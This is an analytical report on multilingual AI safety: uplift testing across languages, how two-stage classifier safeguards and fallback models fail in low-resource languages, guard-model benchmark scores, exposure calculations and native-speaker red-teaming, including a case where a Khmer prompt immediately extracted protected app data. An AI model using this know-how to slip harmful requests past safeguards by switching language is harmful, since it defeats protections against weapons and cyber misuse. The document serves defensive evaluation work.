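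The evidence mostly supports the first premise. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested AI agents on skills such as searching for information, adapting to changes and handling ambiguous requests. Scores were highest in English for nearly every combination of agent and skill, and fell most in Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. But some gaps were small. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 75.6% on adapting to changes in English and averaged 73.0% in the other languages. The tasks were ordinary, so the results are only indirect evidence about dangerous ones.

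Even if the premise holds, an English test limits only the success rate with the model. The most that uplift can be in another language is:

maximum uplift = success rate with the model in English − success rate without the model in the other language

In the earlier example, this gives 40 − 10 = 30 points. The true uplift in the other language was 25 points, which is within the limit but well above the 10 points measured in English.

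The limit is most useful when a model is weak. If only 2% of people succeed with the model in English, uplift can't exceed two percentage points in any language, and a developer can reasonably stop testing there. The Apertus result comes close to this case. For a model that gives substantial help in English, the limit is too loose to be reassuring.

As models improve in other languages, uplift measured in English becomes more likely to understate uplift in those languages. If a model scores 20 points lower in another language, people using only local resources must score more than 20 points below their English counterparts before the uplift exceeds the English figure. If the model loses only 2.6 points, as Opus 4.7 did on adapting to changes, a small disadvantage in local resources is enough.

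An average score can also hide individual tasks on which the model does better in another language. Suppose a model answers 150 of 200 questions correctly in English and 140 in Korean, and 12 of the Korean successes are on questions it got wrong in English. Someone who tried both languages could get 162 correct answers, or 81%, so the English score of 75% would understate what the model can provide. Testers can look for this by asking the model the same questions in both languages and having a specialist read those it answered correctly only in Korean. Some of these correct answers will be luck, so testers should repeat the questions before drawing a conclusion.

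How well an English result applies to other languages also depends on the field. Much of the work in cyber attacks is in code, and programmers everywhere use many of the same tools and English documentation, so their resources probably differ less by language. The exceptions are attacks that depend on reading or writing another language, such as those on systems with Korean manuals and interfaces. In biology and chemistry, people depend more on textbooks, papers and advice, so an English result is a weaker guide.

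Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns well-resourced teams trying to make a new weapon. Such teams can hire people who read English, so an English test is a reasonable basis for deciding whether a model meets the threshold, provided its questions draw on knowledge from other languages. The CB-1 threshold concerns people with only basic technical training, whose resources besides the model may vary greatly by language. Recent Claude models already carry the CB-1 label, so finding more uplift in Indonesian than in English wouldn't change it, but it would show that a failure of the biology classifiers in Indonesian could do more harm than the same failure in English.

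A developer that can't afford full trials in every language could run one good trial in English, then recruit a control group in each of several other languages to attempt the task without the model. Subtracting a control group's success rate from the rate for English participants who used the model gives the maximum uplift for that language. Only participants in the English trial would need access to a model without safeguards, though the task itself would still be sensitive. The estimate would be too low if the model performed better in that language than in English, so the developer should first run its automated tests in each language.

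## Making access restrictions work in every language

Developers whose models could help someone make a weapon or break into a network have to decide who can get that help. Some now offer a restricted version to everyone and a less restricted version to people they have vetted. Language matters for both, because the classifiers that block harmful requests have to work in the user's language, and the reviewers who approve applications have to be able to read them.

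### One model, two levels of access

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights (the numbers set during training), so they contain the same knowledge of pathogens and software flaws. If a classifier misses a dangerous request in Khmer, an ordinary Fable user gets about the same help as a vetted Mythos user.

The Life Sciences Verification Program relaxes some of the biology safeguards for vetted users. At the September 2026 release, Anthropic expected its Cyber Verification Program to do the same for security work soon, and until then it recommended using Opus 5 through that programme. Any business on the Claude Enterprise plan can also use Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1. It scans the customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes for a person to review, without giving the customer direct access to the model.

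In a post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, offer far more to attackers than to defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as testing a network by trying to break into it, are routine for security professionals but look like real attacks. Low-risk dual uses are more useful for defence than for attack, and benign uses include fixing known bugs and studying for a professional certificate. The classifiers should block the first two groups and allow the fourth. They allow much of the third but block a large fraction of it as a precaution.

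In the high-risk group, whether work is legitimate or an attack depends on who is doing it and with whose permission. A classifier can't verify either from the conversation alone, in any language. Anthropic therefore blocks the whole group for ordinary Fable users until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.

**Fallback models.** On most interfaces, when the classifiers flag a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it. The classifiers fired consistently across Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on such tasks. If the classifiers miss a request because of the language it is written in, the attacker gets an answer from Fable 5.1 instead, and the difference in capability may be large. In the test with Firefox flaws, Mythos 5.1 built 245 working exploits in 250 attempts, while even Opus 5 built only 131.

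When a harmless question is blocked by mistake, a fallback is better for the user than a refusal because they still get an answer. But it makes test results harder to interpret. Suppose a tester sends Fable harmless biology questions and finds the answers slightly worse in Yoruba than in English. Fable may be weaker in Yoruba, or the fallback model, Opus 4.8, may have written more of the Yoruba answers. Testers should record which model answered each question wherever the interface shows it.

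Restrictions also vary between models from the same company. Anthropic gives Opus 5.5 broader biology safeguards than Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5, and these also limit some research abilities with both good and harmful uses. A check of Sonnet's safeguards in Hindi therefore doesn't cover Opus's.

OpenAI also limits the cyber functions of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, and has an access programme called Daybreak. Google started the release of its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access. Anyone judging any of these arrangements would want to know which languages the classifiers were trained on, how many harmful requests they catch and how many harmless ones they block in each language, and in which languages people can apply for fuller access.

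### What small error rates do to a million requests

A classifier's recall is the share of harmful requests that it catches, which is the same measure as a judge's sensitivity. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it blocks.

Suppose a model receives one million requests in a language, 100 of them harmful. The table compares a good classifier with a weaker one.

| | Recall 95%, false-positive rate 0.1% | Recall 70%, false-positive rate 1% |
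|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 95 | 70 |
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 30 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 1,000 | about 10,000 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | about 9% | about 0.7% |

The weaker classifier misses six times as many harmful requests as the good one and blocks ten times as many harmless ones. Even with the good classifier, more than nine out of ten blocks are wrong, because harmful requests are rare. A block is therefore poor evidence that a particular user meant harm.

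Overall figures can hide poor performance in one language. If the good classifier's rates apply to English and the weaker classifier's to a language with 2% of the traffic, and harmful requests are equally common in both, the overall false-positive rate is 0.118% and the overall recall is 94.5%, which would not worry a developer who saw only those totals.

Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which to block. Lowering the threshold in the weaker language would catch more harmful requests but also block more harmless ones. Getting recall back to 95% might raise the false-positive rate to 6%, or 60,000 harmless requests blocked. Raising the threshold until the false-positive rate fell to 0.1% might cut recall to 40%. The developer can match the English figure for either recall or false blocks by changing the threshold, but needs a better classifier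 to match both.

Anthropic sets its thresholds with what it calls a safety margin, so a request must look very clearly safe to get through. It made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new classifier, it acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging.

A wide margin may affect some languages more than others. Suppose a classifier blocks anything it rates as more than 10% likely to be harmful. It might rate a harmless question at 2% in English but 12% in Yoruba because it was trained on few harmless questions in Yoruba. Widening the margin would then block many more Yoruba speakers than English speakers. But if the classifier gives low scores to unfamiliar text, the margin could offer less protection in Yoruba. Only testing the classifier in the language can show which of these happens.

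Testing for false blocks is easier than testing for misses because harmless requests are plentiful. If a classifier blocks none of 3,000 harmless requests in a language, a developer can be about 95% confident that its false-positive rate for such requests is below 0.1%. The requests should resemble what people ask in practice, including technical questions, since everyday chat rarely scores near the blocking threshold.

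### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic describes its classifiers in detail but reports very little about language. Fable 5.1's cyber safeguard has two stages. A probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's activations, screens all traffic and passes on anything that looks related to cyber attacks. The probe and a separate language model then decide together whether to block the conversation. For training, Anthropic collected forbidden cyber exchanges, altered them to resemble the attacks it was most concerned about, and gave extra weight to long agent tasks. It does not state which languages the examples were in.

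In Anthropic's coverage test, Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the maximum score for flagging harmful cyber requests. The score is not broken down by language. If the test was entirely in English, the score would be no evidence of how well the classifiers flag such requests in Korean.

Anthropic's figures on false blocks also lack a breakdown by language. Fable 5.1 blocks significantly fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. To measure this, Anthropic sampled real cyber-related conversations with two earlier models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Customers hold these conversations in many languages, so Anthropic could detect the language of each one automatically and publish a block rate for the most common languages. Its own staff and outside firms also tested how well the safeguards resist deliberate attack, but Anthropic doesn't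 break down those results by language either.

Anthropic's tests in seven languages can't fill this gap, because they ran without the production classifiers.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a way to train classifiers using a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted content. They had a language model generate examples of both, then varied the examples in several ways, including translating them into other languages. Adding more kinds of variation generally improved the classifiers, but the paper's main results don't show how much translation contributed.

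In an automated test, the system refused more than 95% of attempts to get past its safeguards, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The team built the test from variations it had left out of the training data. Because the training data included translations, the test probably contained few or no plain translations, so the 95% figure is weak evidence of how well the safeguards work in other languages.

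Sharma and colleagues also checked 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's website and found that the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 extra refusals, far too few to compare refusal rates across languages.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), tested the next version on a much larger sample, running it for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it affect users. It flagged 0.05% of requests. This rate is very low, but if all the flags were in a language with 1% of the traffic, the rate for that language would be 5%, though nothing suggests this happened. Anthropic probably has enough data from that month to calculate the rate for dozens of languages.

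Anthropic has also drafted a scale for rating the severity of bypasses of its cyber safeguards. The ratings depend on how much an attacker gains, how many different tasks the method works on, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily people can find the method. Anthropic's post about the scale doesn't cover language. If a classifier worked badly in a whole language, that weakness would probably get a high severity rating, because it would affect many tasks and people could find it by accident.

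### How a classifier learns more languages

A developer can add languages to the classifier's training data, start from a multilingual model, translate requests before classifying them, or use the main model's activations as the classifier's input. Most real systems combine some of these methods.

**Training examples.** Translating existing examples is the cheapest way to get training data. PolyGuard, a safety classifier that anyone can download, was trained on collected examples translated by a language model. Poor translations teach a classifier the wrong boundary between safe and unsafe content, and language models make many mistakes in low-resource languages, such as the Bengali errors that Ning and colleagues found.

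An unbalanced training set is another danger. If a developer worried about attacks in other languages translates only harmful examples, the classifier may learn to treat Yoruba itself as a sign of danger. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an open guard model from the company Astroware AI, describes a way to avoid this. The developers generated data in 46 languages and balanced harmful and harmless examples in each. For each harmful subcategory, they also produced harmless requests on the same subject with similar vocabulary. For example, a request to write malware might have a counterpart from someone defending a network against it. The classifier then has to learn the difference in purpose because it can't rely on language or topic.

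*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids translation by taking safety rules from 17 regulatory sources in their original languages and having language models write requests that break or follow each rule. It covers 13 language settings, counting Canadian French separately from French, and has 31,000 examples for training and 20,000 for testing. All of these languages are far more common online than Yoruba or Khmer, in which a model might write poor examples even without translating.

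Checking such data requires speakers of each language. Zhao and colleagues had five language models label every example and kept those on which at least four agreed. Speakers of the languages then checked a sample and agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time on average. Some of the disagreement may reflect borderline cases, but disagreement on nearly one label in five leaves a lot of uncertainty in a classifier's training data.

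Many classifiers are themselves language models with extra training, so they start with the original model's language abilities. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers were consistently more robust. But classifiers have to process a lot of traffic, so developers have a strong reason to choose small ones. Anthropic built the second stage of its *Constitutional Classifiers++* system from Haiku 4.5.

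Small models lose the most ability in low-resource languages, as the Yoruba scores of Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2 showed. A developer's main model could therefore understand a Yoruba request very well when its smaller classifier doesn't. Safety training may narrow this gap, but developers should check for it whenever they upgrade the main model and keep the old classifier.

A developer can translate every request into English and use a single English classifier. Adding a language then takes little extra work, and investigators can read the same English text that the classifier received. But translation errors can cause the classifier to block a harmless question, if an ordinary laboratory term is translated as an alarming one, or to miss a dangerous request, if the translation leaves out the dangerous detail.

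Answers are harder to translate in time. Anthropic's classifiers check an answer while the model is writing it and can stop it before it is finished. Translation software often needs the end of a sentence before it can translate the beginning, especially between languages with different word orders. The developer would have to either hold back each sentence until the translation was ready or let the user see text that the classifier hadn't checked.

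Translation could still provide a useful second check. Suppose a classifier that reads Yoruba directly catches 70% of harmful requests, and an English classifier working on translations catches 80%. If their mistakes were unrelated, blocking whatever either one flagged would catch 94%. In practice, their misses would probably overlap more than that, so the combined rate would be lower, and the two together would block more harmless requests than either would alone.

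**Probes.** The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability with the function σ:

P(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The main model has already calculated the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 calculations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

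A probe can draw on the main model's knowledge of a language, so it needn't share a small classifier's weakness. But the signal it detects may be weaker in low-resource languages, as it was in the small models that Aziz and colleagues studied. A threshold chosen mostly on English requests could then miss many harmful requests in those languages. A developer might be able to fix this by setting a separate threshold for each language, at least where it has some labelled examples.

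Averaging the probe's score over a fixed number of tokens may also work differently across languages. During training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't cause a block. Sixteen tokens might contain a dozen English words but only four or five in a language that the model splits into small fragments. The effect could be minor, and a developer could easily test it.

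### Two stages can multiply a weakness

In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, the probe checked everything and sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. The second classifier never saw the rest. The system's recall is therefore the probe's recall multiplied by the share of those requests that the second stage blocks:

overall recall = recall of the probe × recall of the second stage

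Suppose the probe sends 99% of harmful English requests to the second classifier, which blocks 96% of them, so overall recall is 95%. If the rates in Yoruba are 80% and 90%, overall recall falls to 72%. Retraining the second classifier on more Yoruba could raise recall to 80% at most, because the other 20% of harmful requests never reach it.

The probe also influences the final decision. The system blocks a request if this combined score is high enough:

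final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the blocking threshold is 1 and the second classifier gives a harmful request a score of 2 in both English and Yoruba. If the probe also gives it 2 in English, the final score is 2 and the system blocks the request. If the probe gives it 0 in Yoruba, just high enough to send it to the second classifier, the probe's low score pulls the final score down to 0.9 and the request gets through.

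A developer could send all traffic in its weakest languages to the second stage. For a language with 1% of the traffic, this would raise the share of all traffic escalated from 5.5% to only about 6.4%, assuming the rate in other languages stayed the same. The developer would also need to give the probe less weight in that language.

Both stages are worth using. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the second classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than combining two ordinary classifiers. Anthropic estimates that the whole system adds roughly 1% to computing costs, compared with 23.7% for the first version. The savings leave more money for languages that need additional checks. However, the researchers compared the probe and the classifier on a combined set of requests, and the two may well share more mistakes in a language that was rare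 in the training data of both.

### How open guard models score

Published results by language come mainly from open guard models. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), a report on another guard system, gives F1 scores (out of 100) for several of these models on the toxicity benchmark RTP-LX. The version it uses covers 40 languages, and the table shows five of them and two averages.

| Guard model | English | Chinese | Japanese | Indonesian | Arabic | 30 smaller languages in the test | All 40 |
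|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 92.1 | 90.6 | 91.3 | 75.3 | 88.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 75.8 | 72.9 | 67.2 | 61.8 | 50.9 | 51.6 | 55.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 47.4 | 49.2 | 50.7 | 46.6 | 46.0 | 46.6 |
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9 | 80.6 | 53.1 | 41.5 | 17.3 | 37.5 | 43.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 37.6 | 35.1 | 50.2 | 40.7 | 44.4 | 42.7 | 41.7 |

WildGuard has the best English score in the table and by far the worst Arabic score. A developer who chose a guard model by its English score would pick WildGuard over Qwen3Guard and get a system that hardly works in Arabic. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, similarly found that every family of models it tested scored highest in English. One model reached 98.56 in English, and the paper calls such results a "deceptive ceiling".

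A safeguard needs high scores as well as a small gap between languages. Llama Guard 3 scores nearly the same in English as in the other languages, but it does poorly in all of them. Meta trained it on a fixed list of risks that may not match this benchmark's definition of toxic language, which may partly explain its low scores. To handle such differences in definition, Qwen3Guard has a strict setting that counts controversial text as unsafe and a loose one that counts it as safe, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). The table uses the strict setting, but the 4B model's averages under the two settings differ by only 0.1 points.

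F1 also doesn't distinguish misses from false blocks. A classifier could score 83.9 by catching 72% of harmful prompts with no false alarms, which would let attackers through, or by catching all of them while 28% of its flags were wrong, which would annoy legitimate users. As with LLM judges, developers should publish both error rates for each language.

*Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compares two guard models with human judgement on 50 harmful prompts per language.

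| Language | Qwen Guard agreed with people | Gemma Guard agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 100% | 88% |
| Bengali | 86% | 80% |
| Telugu | 86% | 76% |
| Swahili | 70% | 64% |

Both did worst in Swahili. The test used only 50 prompts, so Qwen Guard's true rate in Swahili could reasonably be anywhere from 56% to 81%, but even 81% is well below its Korean result. The labellers read the answers in Korean translations by GPT-5, so some of the apparent mistakes in Swahili may come from the translation.

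Benchmarks also exaggerate how often a classifier would block ordinary users, because benchmark writers deliberately include harmless prompts that look dangerous, while most real traffic looks nothing like an attack. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that, on average over seven benchmarks, its smaller model missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. Anthropic's system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, but the two flagging rates come from different kinds of prompts, so they do not show that Anthropic's classifiers are better.

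None of these scores measures how well a guard model recognises a request for help with a pathogen in a particular language. RTP-LX covers toxic language, which a classifier can often recognise from a few words. Biology requests may be easier to recognise if users write technical terms in English, or harder if the danger depends on a detail of the procedure. Most of the scores are for classifying requests, but a restricted system also needs to classify answers, which *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a report on another guard model, describes as the more challenging task.

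### Language is not location

Developers also restrict access by country and by ownership. A developer might enforce a list of supported countries by checking the user's internet connection, phone number or payment card. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its regional restrictions to companies anywhere in the world that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions such as China.

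Language is a poor substitute for either kind of rule. People speak Persian in Iran, Afghanistan and Tajikistan, and in large communities in North America and Europe. Many people in Kazakhstan use Russian every day. A Chinese-speaking engineer may work for a Singaporean company with no Chinese owners, and a company that the ownership rule excludes may have staff who write only in English.

Suppose 10,000 people use a model in Persian and 1,000 of them are in a country where the developer doesn't allow access. Blocking Persian would shut out 9,000 permitted users, and the other 1,000 could switch to English. The block would also remove the developer's best chance to see misuse in Persian, because everyone who stayed would write in another language.

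A classifier trained on unbalanced data can unintentionally create a partial ban on a language. A developer can check for this by translating several thousand harmless requests into Persian, having Persian speakers correct the translations, and comparing their block rate with that of the English originals.

Developers can still use threat activity in a region to choose which languages to test without treating everyone who writes in those languages as a suspect.

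Reviewers also need language skills to enforce ownership rules fairly. A company's shareholder register may be in Turkish or Chinese, and its parent company's name may have several spellings in Latin letters. A reviewer who can't read the documents may approve a company that the rule excludes or reject one that it allows. Requiring a certified English translation helps, but it costs the applicant money, and the reviewer still has to know which documents to ask for.

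### Researchers who work in other languages

Classifiers for dangerous subjects make most of their mistakes near those subjects, so scientists have harmless requests blocked more often than other users do. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions than for general traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than an ordinary classifier did. A scientist writing in a language the classifier handles badly could be affected by both problems.

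The microbiologist in Ibadan has a few options when Fable blocks her question. She can rewrite it in English, which takes time and may be hard if she writes her notes and talks with colleagues in Yoruba. She can use Sonnet 5.5, which has narrower biology restrictions than Opus 5.5 but loses more of its ability in Yoruba. Or she can apply for verified access, after which the biology classifiers would affect her work much less.

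Verified access could therefore most help people whose languages the classifiers handle worst, but they may also find it the hardest to get. A reviewer in California can quickly confirm that a large American university exists and employs the applicant. Checking a small Nigerian laboratory whose documents are in an unfamiliar format takes longer, and a cautious reviewer may reject the application.

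Developers could make verification fairer without lowering the standard of proof by accepting documents in the original language and paying for translation. Universities, scientific academies or national biosafety bodies could confirm that an institution is real and has a legitimate reason to work with a pathogen. These partners could favour well-connected applicants or give in to political pressure, so the developer would still need to make the final decision.

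Developers could also publish the number of applications, the approval rate and the typical waiting time for each language or region. A lower approval rate for one group would not prove unfairness, because its applicants may have had weaker evidence or different purposes. But if qualified applicants in one region waited three months while those elsewhere waited a week, the developer would have a clear problem to fix.

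Loosening the classifiers for Yoruba would spare the microbiologist some false blocks, but it would be a poor solution because anyone could then get harmful requests through more easily by writing them in Yoruba. For the most dangerous subjects, it is probably right to keep recall the same in every language, even though speakers of some languages will have more harmless requests blocked until the classifiers improve. In the meantime, the developer can reduce the burden with a second automated check before a block takes effect and a quick appeal to someone who reads the language.

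Adding more examples of harmless requests to the training data would help in the longer run. Sharma and colleagues say that defining permitted content is essential for limiting unnecessary refusals. A few thousand ordinary questions from Nigerian laboratories, in the mix of Yoruba and English that scientists there use in writing, may help more than a larger set of textbook translations. The developer would need to get the scientists' consent and remove sensitive details.

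Developers still need language coverage when they verify users. Someone could steal a verified account, or its owner could lend it to a person the developer has never checked. Mythos has fewer blocks than Fable, so a stolen or lent Mythos account is more dangerous, and the developer depends more on monitoring that works in the language of the conversation.

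## What testing in more languages adds to security

An attacker can write in any language, so a model is only as secure as it is in the language where its safeguards are weak but its answers are still competent. The language with the fewest refusals isn't always the most useful to an attacker, because a model that rarely refuses may write mostly nonsense, as Dahir's small models did in Somali.

### Exposure

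A simple measure combines the two:

exposure = chance that the safeguards fail × usefulness of the model's help

The chance of failure is the share of harmful requests that get past every layer of protection, including the classifiers. Usefulness runs from 0, for help that adds nothing, to 1, for the best help the model could give in any language. The figures in this table are invented.

| Language | Safeguards fail | Usefulness | Exposure |
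|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 0.95 | 0.95% |
| A middling language | 8% | 0.85 | 6.8% |
| A very low-resource language | 30% | 0.15 | 4.5% |
| The same low-resource language after the model improves | 30% | 0.60 | 18% |

Before the model improves, exposure is highest in the middling language, at about seven times the English figure. A developer would miss this by testing only ability, which is highest in English, or only refusals, which are least reliable in the very low-resource language. To find the weakest point, developers need to run both tests in the same languages.

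Testing adds security only if the developer fixes the failures it reveals, and the next-weakest language limits the benefit of each fix. If the developer cuts the failure rate in the middling language from 8% to 1%, exposure there falls to 0.85%, but an attacker can switch to the very low-resource language, where exposure is still 4.5%. Preventing every failure in English would not reduce the highest exposure.

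### When a model gets better at a language

In the last row of the table, exposure quadruples although the safeguards fail no more often than before. The model's poor command of the language had been protecting against misuse, and the upgrade removed that protection. A developer should therefore run new safeguard tests in a language whenever the model becomes noticeably more capable in it. Ordinary upgrades can bring such gains, as happened with Anthropic's Sonnet models in Yoruba.

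The example may overstate the risk, because a model that understands a language better may also recognise more harmful requests in it. But the failure rate would have to fall from 30% to 7.5% just to keep exposure at 4.5%, and testing is the only way to find out whether it has.

A developer could decide in advance when to act by choosing the highest exposure it will accept:

usefulness that calls for action = highest acceptable exposure / failure rate

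With an exposure limit of 5% and a safeguard failure rate of 30%, exposure reaches the limit when capability is about 0.17. Capability in the example is 0.15, so even a small improvement in that language would call for better safeguards. If the failure rate were below 5%, exposure would stay under the limit however capable the model became.

Knowledge tests such as Global-MMLU are cheap enough for a developer to run on every release, and the results could prompt a closer look. The strongest models already score almost as well in many languages as they do in English, so the developer would also need to test their writing.

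### Where the calculation can mislead

An attacker who can't read a language can use translation software, but the answers may lose some of their usefulness. In the example, translation would have to remove about 86% of the usefulness of answers in the middling language before English became equally attractive. The loss probably depends on the subject. Translation leaves computer code almost unchanged, but one wrong quantity can ruin a laboratory procedure, and an attacker with little training might not notice the error. Translation software is also likely to be poor in the languages where safeguards are weakest. Testers could measure the loss by having a specialist grade both the original answers and machine translations of them, with the translation software running on the developer's own computers to prevent leaks.

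Multiplying the two numbers assumes that the answers safeguards miss are as useful as the model's answers in general. They may be less useful if the safeguards fail mainly when the model has misunderstood the request. Grading the answers that got through and counting how many would have helped is more accurate. Multiplying still gives a useful first estimate when a developer has refusal rates and ability scores but no specialist who reads the language.

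The usefulness of a model's answers is a reasonable substitute for uplift when an attacker can work in any language, since changing the language of a request doesn't change which books and websites they can use. Usefulness may understate the uplift for people who read only a language with little reference material.

If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a chance of about 10% in English and 57% in the middling language of getting past the safeguards at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a safeguard that blocks one request will probably block a similar one. An attacker also has to find the weak language, and each failed attempt gives the developer's monitors a chance to notice the account, but only if the monitors work in that language.

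An AI agent may read documents and web pages that someone other than the user wrote, in a language the user did not choose. The Frontier Model Forum warns that screening built around English can miss hostile instructions in another language. A company whose staff write only in English could therefore still be exposed to such instructions through a supplier's invoice in Thai.

Exposure also leaves out how many people will try to misuse the model and how much damage they could do. It is most useful for deciding which languages' safeguards to test and repair first.

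### What native speakers find

Translated tests miss local harms. The best-documented attempt to find such harms comes from Singapore. In November and December 2024, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and the non-profit Humane Intelligence had people from nine Asian countries test four models for cultural bias: Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B, Aya 23 8B and SEA-LION, a model for South-East Asian languages.

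According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology took part in person and 308 people online. The specialists first discussed which biases mattered in their countries, starting from the nine categories of an American benchmark. The Indian group's top concern was caste, which is not one of the nine. Vietnamese participants raised bias against the young, the reverse of the age bias that Western tests usually measure. Even an accurate Hindi or Vietnamese translation of the American benchmark would not have tested for either bias.

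The testers then wrote to the models as ordinary users, without using technical tricks, and flagged answers they considered biased. Trained annotators decided which flags to accept.

| | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged in person | 829 | 1,380 |
| Flags accepted | 408 | 927 |
| Share accepted | 49.2% | 67.2% |

The online round added another 1,887 accepted cases. In the in-person round, 86.1% of the accepted cases took only one message.

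Some of these cases would be hard to recognise without local knowledge. In one, a tester asked for a dialogue between three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave them Chinese, Indian and Malay names respectively, matching local stereotypes, though no single sentence in the answer is offensive. In another, a Thai tester gave the model a false, insulting meaning for an idiom about older women, and the model repeated it. The idiom often refers to someone who has gained skill through experience.

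IMDA takes the results as a sign that safeguards against bias may be weaker outside English, but the acceptance rates are poor evidence for this. They cover only the answers that testers had already flagged, so they mainly show how often annotators agreed with testers. The annotators also differed, since IMDA-affiliated staff graded the English answers and each country had its own annotator for its language. IMDA acknowledges that the larger number of cases in regional languages may partly reflect testers who write better in those languages. It also notes that some prompts forced a choice between two groups, and the model may simply have picked the first one.

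The exercise is much better evidence that native speakers find problems that translation misses, but it concerned bias, not weapons or cyber attacks. Chemical reactions are the same in every country, so local knowledge may reveal fewer new problems in the science itself. It probably matters more for practical questions, such as which materials a country regulates and how strictly its suppliers check their customers.

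IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a second challenge, closer to security, in which more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected information from simulated apps. One participant needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to succeed in English, but succeeded at once in Khmer. IMDA suggests that the model may not have recognised that different Khmer phrases referred to the same protected information.

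This is a single case that IMDA chose as an illustration, and the full report is not yet out. A participant who had already broken the app in English may also have found it easier the second time. Still, the case shows why some failures matter even in a language the model handles badly. A leaked password is just as useful whether the conversation was in Khmer or English. Developers of apps that hold confidential data should therefore include very low-resource languages in their leak tests, even if they leave those languages out of tests on laboratory procedures.

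### Language skill for defenders

Governments want multilingual models for their own security work, such as reading foreign documents and intercepted messages. In June 2025, Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for US agencies that work in classified environments. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes them as more proficient in "languages and dialects critical to national security operations", but it names no language and gives no scores. Nextgov's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) describes the language improvement as a better ability to detect different languages and dialects, which is a smaller achievement than understanding them.

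Claude Gov also refuses less often when users give it classified material. Better language skills and fewer refusals would both increase the risk in a public product, so such a model's security depends heavily on who can use it.

The models' current role is unclear. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to lift restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. An appeals court upheld the designation in September, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026). A newer agreement gives civilian agencies discounted access to a separate product, Claude for Government, for sensitive but unclassified work.

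Anthropic's rivals put different weight on language. OpenAI (2025) announced custom national security models "on a limited basis" without mentioning languages, and xAI also offers custom models for national security. Cohere, which specialises in business and government customers, makes languages central to its pitch. In testimony to the US Senate Armed Services Committee, Ferris said Cohere's models cover more than 23 languages and gave the analysis of Pashto as an example. A Cohere product brief for intelligence agencies advertises more than 109. An agency can't tell from either number how well a model reads Pashto, so it would need its own test with Pashto speakers. Ferris also claimed that training on more languages makes a model's answers safer overall. That may be true, but Cohere has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells multilingual models.

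Armed forces also buy dedicated translation tools. The Pentagon's AI office gave the translation company LILT a contract that will serve the US Army, Navy and Air Force, according to Intelligence Community News' *LILT secures contract from CDAO*. DefenseScoop's *CDAO invests in AI-enabled translation for military-wide use*, citing a press release, reports that an army institute used LILT's software to translate a staff officers' course into Spanish in a few weeks instead of a year. Spanish is one of the easiest languages for such software, so this result is weak evidence of how well it would translate Pashto. Slang and code words are harder still. IARPA's *DECIPHER*, a US intelligence research programme, aims to detect such terms in multilingual text and speech and work out what they mean. Similar methods could eventually help developers monitor misuse, since people who want to avoid detection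 also change their vocabulary.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs* (2026) argues that none of this can replace military linguists. It points out that Israel's armed forces plan to recruit more language staff after relying too much on technology before the war in Gaza. Its claim that Swahili lacks enough training data seems out of date for written text, because the strongest models now do well in Swahili on general-knowledge tests. The argument is stronger for speech, gestures and military vocabulary, which those tests don't measure.

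Most defenders work outside intelligence agencies, for example in the IT department of a hospital in Vietnam. An attacker can choose the language with the weakest safeguards, but the hospital's staff have to deal with a fraudulent email in the language it arrived in and explain the problem to colleagues in Vietnamese. If a model is worse in Vietnamese, or its classifiers block more harmless requests in Vietnamese, the defenders lose help that attackers can still get in another language.

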